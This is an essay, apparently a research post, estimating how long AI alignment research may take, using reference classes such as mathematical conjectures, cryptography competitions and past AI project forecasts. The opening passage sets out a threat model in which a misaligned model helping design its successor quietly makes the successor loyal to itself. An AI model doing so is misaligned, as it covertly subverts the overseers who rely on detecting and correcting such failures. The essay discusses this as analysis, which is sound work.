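Yudkowsky doubts that alignment researchers will get a second attempt, though in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* he doesn't claim that the problem would be beyond human science with a hundred years and the chance to retry. One commenter on Hubinger's essay thinks they will get many attempts, and compares alignment to bridge building, where engineers learn from each collapse. He or she argues that progress has been smooth and new models are expensive to build, so no single model will suddenly be able to take over. Hubinger accepts that a new model probably couldn't take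 over directly, but argues that companies will use it to help design its successor, and that a misaligned model could quietly make the successor loyal to the model that helped design it. The failure would then spread before anyone noticed it and could learn from it.

The Manhattan Project faced two problems of this kind. In 1942 some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't test this safely, so they calculated that it wouldn't happen and went ahead. The uranium bomb was also never tested as a whole before its use on Hiroshima. Its designers trusted it because they had tested the parts and understood the physics. These cases show that people can get an irreversible step right the first time, but both relied on a theory that covered conditions nobody had yet produced. For alignment, this supports funding theory at least as much as it supports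 a larger budget.

### Did the projects begin with a plan?

Critics of AI companies often say that a project this important should have a plan. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) complained that there were few detailed public plans for the case in which AI could replace a top researcher by 2027. MIRI had earlier challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans, because writing a plan forces people to state their crucial assumptions in one place.

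In a comment under posts by Rohin Shah, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, a reader suggested that large, complex projects should have a roadmap and asked whether that matched Shah's experience. Shah said it was true of moderate projects, up to about ten person-years of research, but not of large ones. The commenter, who said they had not checked, then offered odds of ten to one that three projects like Apollo and the Manhattan Project would all turn out to have had a high-level roadmap quite early. By a roadmap the commenter meant a list of the core technical problems and some plausible solutions to try, even if all of those solutions were later discarded. Shah answered that DeepMind already had a plan by this standard, in a paper of more than a hundred pages, but that people in AI safety usually mean something quite different by the word. The commenter doubted that the paper dealt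 with superintelligence.

The commenter would probably win the bet, judging by the history. In March 1940, nearly two years before the American project began, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a short memorandum in Britain explaining how a uranium bomb could work, how much uranium it might need and how to separate it. Their estimate of the amount was far too low, and the project didn't rely on their method of separation. The scientists who arrived at Los Alamos in 1943 heard a series of lectures on the main problems and the designs under consideration. Apollo also fits the definition, though less closely. When Kennedy announced the goal in May 1961, NASA was studying several possible routes to the Moon, and it didn't choose one until July 1962.

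Shah is right that such a plan settles little. The Manhattan Project's early plans didn't include most of the eventual cost, or the implosion research that became the main work at Los Alamos in 1944. Requiring a detailed roadmap before starting would have stopped both the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

But Frisch and Peierls could calculate that if someone separated enough uranium and brought the pieces together quickly, it would explode. Their numbers were wrong, but physicists knew which quantities to measure and could correct them later. No alignment plan has yet included a comparable calculation. DeepMind's paper lists problems and methods to try, which is all that the commenter's definition required, but nobody can yet calculate whether those methods would be enough for a superintelligent system, even if every one of them works as intended.

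## How long other hard problems took

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are only two cases, and people remember them because they succeeded. A more careful way to use history is to see how long many past problems took, including unsolved ones, a collection that forecasters call a reference class. It gives a starting estimate without special knowledge of the new problem and shows how widely the times vary, but it can't show that the new problem belongs with the old ones. The expected wait for alignment is about a century if the comparison is to famous mathematical conjectures, but a few weeks if it is to ordinary software faults. A reference class also reflects the people and tools of its period, and in mathematics the tools changed a great deal in 2026.

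### Mathematical conjectures

Mathematics has unusually good records, because historians can usually date both a conjecture and its proof. The time between the two varies widely. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that took eight years (Adams, 1963 to 1971), 24 years (Weil, 1949 to 1973) and 78 years (Heawood, 1890 to 1968) to prove.

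Averaging only the solved cases makes problems look too easy because it leaves out those still unsolved. Readers of New Scientist raised this objection in 2011, after Arbesman and Courtland used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50 per cent chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024.

The research group AI Impacts collected the conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the group accounted for conjectures that were still open by using the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The method counts an open conjecture as unsolved up to its present age and then drops it from the calculation.

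Suppose a list has ten conjectures. Mathematicians solve one after 20 years and another after 50. The other eight are still open. Four of these are 30 years old, and four are more than 50 years old. At 20 years, nine out of ten remain unsolved. At 50 years, only five are old enough to count, and four of them remain unsolved. The estimated share still open after 50 years is therefore 9/10 × 4/5, or 72 per cent. Averaging only the two solved cases would suggest a typical wait of 35 years.

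On the real list, the share still open falls by half every 117 years. The chance of a solution within *t* years is therefore 1 − 2^(−*t*/117), or about 6 per cent for ten years. On this curve, the chance for the next decade is the same whether an open conjecture is five years old or two hundred.

In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) compared how long 60 solved conjectures took to solve with the ages of 84 open ones, all from Wikipedia's list. They then simulated lists in which the rate of new conjectures grows by 2 per cent a year and each conjecture is proved after a random time. The simulations best matched the real list when a conjecture's chance of being proved was about 1 per cent a year.

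| | Chance per year | Half-life | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergal | 0.6% | 117 years | 6% | 26% |
| Hisano and Sornette | 1% | 69 years | 10% | 39% |

Other curves fitted the data about as well. Hisano and Sornette warn that there are too few conjectures, and that the number of mathematicians has changed too much, for a firm conclusion. They still gave P versus NP, which remains unsolved, a 41 per cent chance of a solution by 2024. A rate of 1 per cent a year gives that figure over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and the same rate gives 11 per cent over the remaining 12.

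Applying these rates to alignment also requires deciding whether calendar time or effort matters. If work on an old conjecture grew by 2 per cent a year, roughly in line with the world's population, the total effort spent on it doubled about every 35 years, and Bergal's curve implies a 19 per cent chance of success per doubling. At 21 per cent annual growth in staff, the total effort spent on alignment will double nearly three times in the next ten years. That would give a 45 per cent chance of success within the decade, compared with 6 per cent if only calendar time counts. The higher figure is shaky because Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures also grew by about 2 per cent a year, so the attention each one received may not have grown at all. Soares's view of serial time would also favour the lower figure.

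### Work that must withstand an adversary

A mathematician can stop once a proof is correct, but a secure system has to withstand people who look for flaws its designers missed. Alignment researchers would face a similar problem if an AI system tried to deceive them.

Ruling out mistakes in even a small program can take far more labour than writing it. The operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and 200,000 lines of proof, and Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years. In a separate breakdown, the team estimated about two person-years for designing and writing the kernel and about 20 for the proof. Nine of those 20 went on general tools and methods, and the team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only about six person-years, or about three times as much labour as designing and writing it.

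A proof of this kind also depends on its assumptions, and an attacker can exploit a false assumption even if the proof contains no errors. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the program that turns C code into instructions for the processor, worked correctly. According to microkerneldude, a blog by one of the developers, a faulty compiler could still have opened a security hole. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* how they later extended the proof to the machine code. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack that leaks secrets through the way processors run programs. The proof had never covered such leaks.

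Cryptographers usually can't prove that a method is secure, so they rely on many people trying to break it. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a competition for encryption and digital signature methods that would withstand quantum computers. Researchers submitted 82 proposals. NIST chose four in 2022 and published the first standards in 2024, according to CWI's *NIST standardizes quantum safe cryptography methods*. The competition took eight years to produce standards, even though many of the methods predated it.

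*NIST's Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Competition* (Schneier on Security) says that attacks eliminated 25 candidates in the first round and eight more in the second. In 2022, when NIST was about to make its final choice, a researcher showed how to break Rainbow, one of the seven finalists, in about two days on an ordinary laptop. SIKE, one of eight reserve candidates, was broken about six months later. Computational Complexity (2022) notes that both attacks used ordinary computers and that neither affected the four methods NIST had chosen.

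Rainbow's design was 17 years old by then, and the idea behind SIKE was 11. The attack on SIKE relied on a theorem from 1997, which cryptographers could have used from the beginning if anyone had seen the connection. At least two of the 15 methods in the third round failed after more than four years of organised public attack.

Some of this work has to happen in sequence, because people can't attack a design until somebody has settled on it, and a new kind of attack often depends on an earlier one. More attackers would have helped, but nobody knows how many it would have taken to find the 1997 theorem by 2018. The competition also had no natural end point. Confidence in a method grew with each year it survived, and a funder who asked in 2021 whether SIKE was finished would have heard encouraging answers.

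NIST's competition was easier than alignment in one respect, because its attackers were roughly as capable as its designers. People testing an alignment method today may be much less capable than the system it eventually has to control, so their failure to break the method is weaker evidence that it works.

### Problems that lacked the necessary concepts

Soares and Yudkowsky think alignment needs ideas that nobody has yet. Physicists and biologists have solved problems of this kind, but it is hard to say how long the solutions took.

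Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered in 1911 that mercury loses all electrical resistance near absolute zero. Explaining this required quantum mechanics, which arrived around 1925, and for decades afterwards Bohr, Heisenberg, Feynman and others tried and failed. The main clue came in 1950, when experiments showed that the effect depends on the mass of a metal's atoms, which suggested that vibrations of the atoms were involved. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published the accepted theory in 1957, seven years after that clue and 46 years after the discovery.

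Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in 1854 that the Sun shines because it is slowly shrinking, but this would have powered it for only some tens of millions of years. The correct explanation required nuclear physics, which didn't exist yet, and the discovery in 1928 that particles can pass through barriers they lack the energy to climb. Hans Bethe worked out the main reactions by 1939. In genetics, Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, Oswald Avery's group showed in 1944 that DNA carries hereditary information, and James Watson and Francis Crick described DNA's structure in 1953.

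| Problem | Early start | Late start | Solution | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductivity | 1911 | 1950 | 1957 | 46 or 7 |
| The Sun's energy | 1854 | 1928 | 1939 | 85 or 11 |
| Heredity | 1866 | 1944 | 1953 | 87 or 9 |

The early start dates give an average of 73 years and the late ones nine. The end dates are also debatable. In 1986 physicists found materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures, and they still haven't agreed on an explanation, so one could argue that superconductivity has been an open problem for more than a century.

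Work on alignment has no obvious starting date either. It could be 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines pursuing the wrong purpose, or 2000, when the field's oldest institute opened, or around 2020, when large language models gave researchers something to experiment on. People who expect a solution soon are implicitly choosing a late date and assuming that the main clue has already been found. In the three scientific cases, it became clear only in hindsight that the main clue had been found.

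The missing idea sometimes came from another field. In 1915, a hundred more specialists in superconductivity would have achieved little, because the theory they needed came later, from research on atoms and light. If alignment is similar, money may be best spent on a neighbouring subject, but nobody knows which one.

### Which problems people remember

People remember problems partly because they were hard to solve. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their list of conjectures is missing many that mathematicians settled within a few years or decades.

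The effect can be large. If 900 of 1,000 new conjectures are easy, with a half-life of five years, and 100 are hard, with a half-life of 117 years, mathematicians will solve 68 per cent of them within ten years. After 20 years, 145 will still be open, 89 of them hard. Hard problems will then make up 61 per cent of an encyclopedia that lists only problems that survived for 20 years, compared with 10 per cent of the original set. Someone who uses this list to estimate a new conjecture's chances of being solved soon will be far too pessimistic.

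Other biases make the waits look shorter. Bergal points out that people may remember an old conjecture mainly because somebody solved it. The three scientific cases have the same flaw as New Scientist's 18 problems, since all of them have accepted answers. If the list had included the origin of life or the nature of consciousness, the average would have been longer and still rising. Records of open problems can also be wrong. An OpenAI manager claimed in 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found published solutions that the website listing the problems had missed.

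NIST's competition avoids most of these biases because everyone knew the full list of proposals at the start. But it measures how often proposed methods fail, and provides little evidence of how long they took to invent.

Many famous conjectures have resisted generations of researchers, but most work on alignment dates from 2023 or later, and the problem is well known mainly because people fear what would happen if it went unsolved. Alignment may also need only an adequate solution. A proof can't have any gaps, but an imperfect AI system would meet the modest target if it were trustworthy enough to continue the research. Both points suggest that the rate of 6 per cent per decade from famous conjectures is too low for alignment.

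It may be too high because nobody has stated the alignment problem precisely. Mathematicians measure a conjecture's time to proof from when someone writes it down, which leaves out the time spent finding the right question. Alignment researchers still disagree about what a solution would have to show, so by this measure the count may not have started yet.

### What AI did to the record in 2026

Both sets of conjecture data end before AI systems could do much original mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested how much has changed by giving five AI models 68 open conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom picked the ones he considered most difficult and interesting from the 652 open Erdős problems listed on his website at the time. The models had to prove or disprove them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check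 every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

Astra later solved three more in attempts with larger budgets and different setups. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Astra solved two of the five every time it tried them, and another two only once in three attempts.

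According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through a single release by OpenAI. At the historical rate of 1 per cent a year, the expected number of solutions in three months would have been 0.17, so these problems were solved about a hundred times as fast. The new rate is a poor guide to the other 51, because AI systems may have solved the easiest problems first, but it is a better guide than the old half-life.

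On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and that the model tried roughly 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the success rate was about 9 per cent. Outsiders can't check how hard the other problems were, because OpenAI hasn't published the failures.

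OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean versions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the proofs without Lean versions.

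People have checked the manuscripts much more slowly than the model wrote them. Soon after the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some of the most important proofs may take even longer to check. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the groups, found results that depend on other, unverified manuscripts.

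Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an expert audit of 494 items that an AI system had translated into Lean. All of them had passed Lean's checks, but 21 were not faithful to the original papers.

The same difficulty has affected OpenAI's most famous claims. In September its model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that had been open for nearly 90 years. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, this took the model about 88 hours, plus 17 for formalisation and checking. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains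 a valid solution. The institute that offers a prize for solving the problem described it as "apparently" solved, and its review will take a long time.

In October OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official prize problem specifically excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved. A computer that checks only the proof can't assess this objection, because it is about what OpenAI proved.

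### Problems without a checkable proof

AI systems can make thousands of attempts at a conjecture because a computer can reject the failures with little computation. Astra's 172 attempts at problems it never solved cost money, but no mathematician had to read them. An AI system could presumably produce alignment proposals just as quickly, but a person would have to judge each one.

Checking mathematical proofs can take a lot of expert work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that tested four AI systems on ten research problems and accepted proofs in ordinary language. Thirty expert referees graded the 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. The referees could check every answer against a precise question, which people judging an alignment proposal often don't have.

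Some parts of alignment are closer to mathematics. If researchers can state a property of a program exactly, as the seL4 team did, AI systems may be able to write most of the proof, which took that team 20 person-years. Work on monitoring software and on training methods with measurable results could also speed up a lot. But progress on Erdős problems is good evidence only about the parts of alignment research that a machine can check.

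For the rest of the alignment problem, cryptography is probably a better guide than mathematics. A cryptographer can state exactly what an attacker must not be able to do, but usually can't prove that no attacker will do it. Computer tests could confirm that every candidate in NIST's competition worked as designed, but not that it was secure. Rainbow and SIKE passed such tests before researchers broke both in the same year.

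## How earlier estimates of research effort turned out

Old conjectures and broken ciphers show how long problems took to solve, but seldom how long anyone expected them to take. AI researchers have been writing plans since 1955, so we can compare their expectations with the results. The two most famous failures are a workshop on artificial intelligence and a student project on computer vision, each planned for a single summer. Despite their reputations, neither promised to solve its whole problem in that time.

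### Dartmouth, 1956

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten people could study AI at Dartmouth College for two months, a total of about 1.7 researcher-years.

The 1955 Dartmouth proposal starts from the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, but gives no date for this. The group planned to study how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The proposal's only forecast is that a well-chosen group working together for a summer could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems. People who remember it as a promise to build a thinking machine by September are confusing the conjecture with the forecast. Nathaniel Rochester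 of IBM, one of the four proposers, had spent about five years on and off trying to make machines show originality, and wrote in his part of the proposal that he didn't know "how many years or generations" it would take.

The Dartmouth workshop got much less labour than planned. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* uses participants' notes to show that it ran for about eight weeks and that only three people stayed throughout. Between three and eight people came to the daily sessions. If the average was five, the workshop used about half the labour in the proposal. The foundation also paid about half of what the organisers had asked for. In August, John McCarthy asked the others whether they would work together on chess. Marvin Minsky was strongly against it, several others were lukewarm, and the group never found a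 joint project.

McCarthy had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI, which is more than the proposal forecast. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, he says the main reason for the disappointment was that the participants all had their own research agendas and mostly stuck to them.

The forecast did fairly well if judged by its wording. Ray Solomonoff wrote 175 pages on how a machine could learn to predict, which began an influential theory, and Minsky's idea for a program that proves geometry theorems led to a real one at IBM. The most prominent result that summer was the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw, but they had already been working on it for months. Almost any good result would have counted as a significant advance, so the forecast erred more by defining success loosely than by misjudging the size of the task.

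The proposal was more clearly wrong about resources. It said the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of existing computers, not the computers' limited capacity. Modern AI needed vastly more computing power than any machine had in 1955.

### The Summer Vision Project, 1966

In a popular story, told in the xkcd web comic *Tasks*, Minsky asks a couple of undergraduates to spend the summer getting a computer to identify objects through a camera, and half a century later people are still working on it. Academic papers repeat versions of the story. According to *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey of computer vision, Minsky set out to solve visual perception in one summer project. In 2017, Yudkowsky used the story of the two undergraduates as evidence that people underestimate AI problems.

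The project's actual plan is a memo by Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT. Papert (1966), in *The Summer Vision Project*, describes an attempt to build "a significant part of a visual system" and assigns pieces of it to eleven named people. Gerald Sussman, an undergraduate, coordinated the meetings. Sweeney (2016), in *50 years of computer vision*, reports a correction from a colleague, Matthew Turk, who had heard Minsky tell the story to a class. In Turk's account, the group had a specific early goal and put Sussman in charge to get a fresh perspective.

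The memo is dated 7 July and sets goals in order of difficulty:

- In July, the system was to analyse scenes containing balls, bricks and cylinders that didn't overlap, with plain faces and a plain background.
- In August, it was to handle similar objects with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it.
- After that, it was to move on to objects such as tools and cups.

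Eleven people working full-time until the end of August would have put in a little under two researcher-years, about the same as in the Dartmouth proposal.

In spring 1968 the laboratory demonstrated a camera, computer and mechanical arm that could recognise blocks and stack them into towers, as reported in MIT Technology Review's *The tricky challenge of making machines that see* (1968). But in *1968–1969 Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1969) called most past attempts at analysing scenes by computer "rather fruitless" and said that finding the edges of objects was still a problem. Four years later the laboratory's main vision system could deal only with plain, flat-sided objects such as blocks and pyramids, according to Minsky and Papert (1973), in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*. Work on curves, stripes and varied colours was still to be done. So nearly seven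 years after the memo, the main system could not handle the balls and cylinders Papert had planned for July 1966, or do what he had planned for August.

This time the error was in the size of the task. The memo's goals were clear enough to show that the system hadn't met them. The 1969 report also suggests why the work took so long. Most earlier programs cleaned up the picture, found the edges, grouped them into objects and then identified the objects, and mistakes at each stage carried over to the next. A program that missed one edge might merge two blocks into one, and it often couldn't determine whether a faint line was an edge without first identifying the object. Papert had chosen the project partly because it split into sub-problems that people could work on independently. Vision didn't divide so neatly, so a team of eleven made the task look more manageable than it was.

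After seeing one set of deadlines pass, researchers at the same laboratory made a larger forecast and were not much more cautious. In their 1973 proposal, they wrote that they would be surprised if any of their new milestones took as much as three years. One milestone was a robot that could follow a spoken-style instruction to find and replace a faulty diode on a circuit board it had never seen. Another was a robot that could make a cup of instant coffee. The researchers guessed that intelligence has fewer subsystems than an Apollo mission, and thought they had already considered a significant fraction of them. No laboratory had a robot that could do the diode task by 1976, or for decades afterwards.

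### The Singularity Institute and MIRI

The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 and renamed MIRI in 2013, initially planned to build advanced AI itself. In the early 2000s, it guessed on its website that its system would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding. The plan was for a small team of exceptional programmers to write a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve its own code. They would start by creating a new programming language, Flare, which the Institute worked on for a while and then dropped. For most of the years up to 2008, Yudkowsky was the only full-time researcher, so the whole effort in that period probably came to about ten researcher-years.

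Yudkowsky's original plan allowed no time for alignment. In autobiographical essays from 2008, he wrote that he had once believed a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what was right and then do it. He had changed his mind by 2001, when he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, a long design for an AI with benevolent goals, but he later considered that design obsolete too. In the essays he blamed himself for being willing to proceed on ideas that sounded good without understanding them precisely enough to know what such an AI would do. He thought it could have killed everyone if he had been able to build it.

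One of the first estimates of how much work alignment needs was zero. This was a mistake about what the task was, and multiplying the estimate by a correction factor would still have given zero.

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it had spent the past year or more looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than current machine learning, and that it would keep most of the results private. In December 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus. In January 2024 it said that alignment research as a whole was very unlikely to succeed in time, so it would put policy and public communication first.

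These reports are unusually frank about three years of work that did not succeed, but they are hard to learn from. MIRI published little of the work, so outsiders can't tell whether the approach was good but the problem was bigger than expected, or whether the approach would never have worked.

### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It promised its new Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, the modest target described earlier, and then run it on a very large scale to do much of the remaining work towards the demanding one.

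OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its computing power was smaller than it sounded, because the share was of the 2023 amount. If OpenAI's total had tripled each year, the promised computing power would have been only about 2 per cent of the total two years later. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the full amount and had repeatedly turned down requests for more.

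The team's best-known result, from December 2023, was an experiment on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system. The researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the wrong ones. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, much better than its supervisor but below its own full ability. The experiment was a useful way to study the problem but was far from a solution.

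The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike said that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that OpenAI had prioritized "shiny products" over safety.

The programme lasted ten months and its four-year deadline isn't until July 2027, so the estimate hasn't been proved wrong. Those ten months count only as time without success, like time spent on a conjecture that is still open. They are almost no evidence of how hard alignment is, though they reveal quite a lot about staffing plans. Dartmouth had the same trouble on a smaller scale. Anyone who estimates that a team of a certain size needs four years should allow for the chance that the team won't last that long or won't get what it was promised.

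### Wentworth's plan

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, published *The Plan* in December 2021. He proposed to first clear up basic confusions about agency, or what it means for a system to have goals and a model of the world, and then build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. He gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time, although his median estimate was that advanced AI would arrive in only 10 to 15 years.

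Wentworth has since written yearly updates that show how his estimate changed. By the end of 2022 the first step was much the same, but he had replaced the second. He now wanted to look through the concepts an AI had already formed, find one that would make a good goal, and aim the AI at it, rather than teach it human values directly. In a later update he said he and his collaborator, David Lorell, had estimated they would need to be three or four times as productive to feel they were on track. He thought this was possible because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive.

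It is too soon to say whether Wentworth was too optimistic, because the original period doesn't end until 2031 at the earliest. But the second step changed within a year of his writing it down, so if he succeeds in 2031, he will have used a different method from the one he gave odds on, and may have achieved a different goal.

### The planning fallacy

People also underestimate how long tasks will take, even tasks they understand well. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy in 1979. They argued that people base forecasts on how they imagine the work going and pay too little attention to how long similar work has taken.

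In an experiment published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. They also asked for best-case and worst-case dates.

| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27 |
| Best guess | 34 |
| If everything went badly | 49 |
| Actual time | 56 |

About 30 per cent of the students finished their theses by their best-guess date, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date. The average thesis took 1.6 times as long as predicted.

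The factor of 1.6 may not carry over to alignment estimates, because the students knew what a thesis was, had a supervisor who had seen many of them, and faced a deadline. The Summer Vision Project had clear goals but no earlier examples to learn from, and its estimate was too low by a far larger factor. Alignment researchers lack even agreed goals, so their estimates might need to be multiplied by at least 1.6, although some forecasts have turned out to be too high.

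### Forecasts that were too long

In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. Wilbur said he had distrusted himself ever since and avoided all predictions.

He made this forecast, his most pessimistic, after a discouraging summer in which the brothers' new glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published tables. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes, and found that the figures they had relied on were wrong. They had removed the main reason for his pessimism within a few months of the forecast.

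Yudkowsky and others have used this example to argue that a technology can feel decades away to its own inventors when it is nearly finished. Some people apply the argument to alignment, reasoning that researchers who have worked on a problem for years have mostly used up their best ideas, so a survey of them mainly collects the opinions of people whose ideas haven't worked yet. If a newcomer has the right idea next year, nobody could have predicted it from the survey.

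The argument is sound up to a point, but researchers feel much the same when they are stuck on a problem that is decades from being solved. Physicists who couldn't explain superconductivity in 1930 had to wait another 27 years for an explanation. So the Wright example is a reason to give early success some probability, but not to expect it.

The recent record in AI is stronger evidence, because forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress several times. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a computer would need about ten more years to beat a top player without a handicap. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley published forecasts he had commissioned from professional forecasters, including some for MATH, a test of competition mathematics. They expected the best AI system to score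 about 13 per cent by June 2022 and about 50 per cent in 2025, but a Google model reached 50 per cent in June 2022. Forecasters have also overestimated the speed of AI progress. In 1957 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 40.

Performance on Go, chess and the MATH benchmark can be scored, so developers with enough data and computing power could improve their systems by trial and error. Papert's team had too little data and computing power. Alignment researchers now have plenty of both, but they have no reliable way to score the alignment of systems more capable than their testers.

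### How large a correction?

For seven of these forecasts it is possible to compare the expected time with the actual time:

| Forecast | Expected | Actual | Actual divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' theses | 34 days | 56 days | 1.6 |
| Vision goals for August 1966 | under 2 months | over 6 years | at least 45 |
| Computer chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
| Singularity Institute's AI | about 10 years | over 26 years | at least 2.6 |
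| Computer beats a top Go player | 10 years | under 2 years | 0.2 |
| 50% on MATH | about 4 years | under 1 year | 0.2 |
| Powered flight | 50 years | just over 2 years | 0.05 |

The geometric mean of the ratios, in which taking ten times as long as expected and taking a tenth as long cancel out, is almost exactly 1. It depends too heavily on which anecdotes are included to be useful as a correction factor, even though a value of 1 would imply that no correction is needed. Leaving out the Wright brothers raises it to 1.8, and leaving out the vision project instead lowers it to 0.6. Two of the ratios are also minimums, so the true average is somewhat higher.

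The spread is more informative, since a typical error in this table is about a factor of ten in either direction. Suppose someone's best guess is that alignment needs ten more years, and that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with that typical size. There is then a 38 per cent chance that the work takes more than twenty years and a 38 per cent chance that it takes less than five, which someone who took the ten years literally would consider impossible. Applying the thesis students' correction as well raises the best guess to 16 years, but lowers the chance of finishing within five years only to 31 per cent.

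A typical error of a factor of ten is probably too large, because people remember these cases for their bad forecasts. They rarely retell forecasts that were nearly right, such as a six-year estimate for a project that took seven. Retellings also exaggerated the vision project's error by reducing the team from eleven people to two and expanding the goal from part of a visual system to all of vision. With a typical error of a factor of three, the chance of finishing in under five years and the chance of needing more than twenty each fall to 26 per cent, which still leaves about half the probability outside a fairly wide range.

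The case for correcting only some estimates is stronger than the case for correcting all of them. The students, Papert and the Singularity Institute forecast their own projects, all of which ran over. The Go and MATH forecasters predicted when anyone in a large and growing industry would reach a measurable goal, and they were too cautious. If a researcher expects a particular programme to produce a trustworthy method in four years, it seems reasonable to add at least the students' 60 per cent, and more if the programme has no precedent. If the work has a reliable score, such as how often a model takes a forbidden shortcut in a given test, recent experience suggests leaving the estimate as it is, or perhaps shortening it.

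Neither adjustment corrects for a poorly defined task, which was the problem in several of the most important cases. Dartmouth's organisers never said what would count as an advance, the Singularity Institute at first left alignment out of its plan, and Wentworth replaced half of his plan within a year. Multiplying an estimate helps only if it was an estimate of the right task. In alignment the task itself may change, and most changes so far have made it larger.

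## What limits progress: money, people, ideas, compute or access to models

OpenAI's Superalignment team was reportedly short of computing power, so ten more researchers would probably not have helped it much. The binding constraint is the input that would currently speed up progress the most if there were more of it. An estimate of the remaining work can be badly wrong if it counts a different input.

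### A field with too few leads

Suppose every alignment project needs one research lead, who chooses the question and judges the results, and four contributors, who write the code and run the experiments. A field with 40 leads and 360 contributors can run only 40 projects, which occupy 160 of the contributors. The other 200 have no lead to work under. The field could start another project by adding one lead, but not by hiring 100 more contributors.

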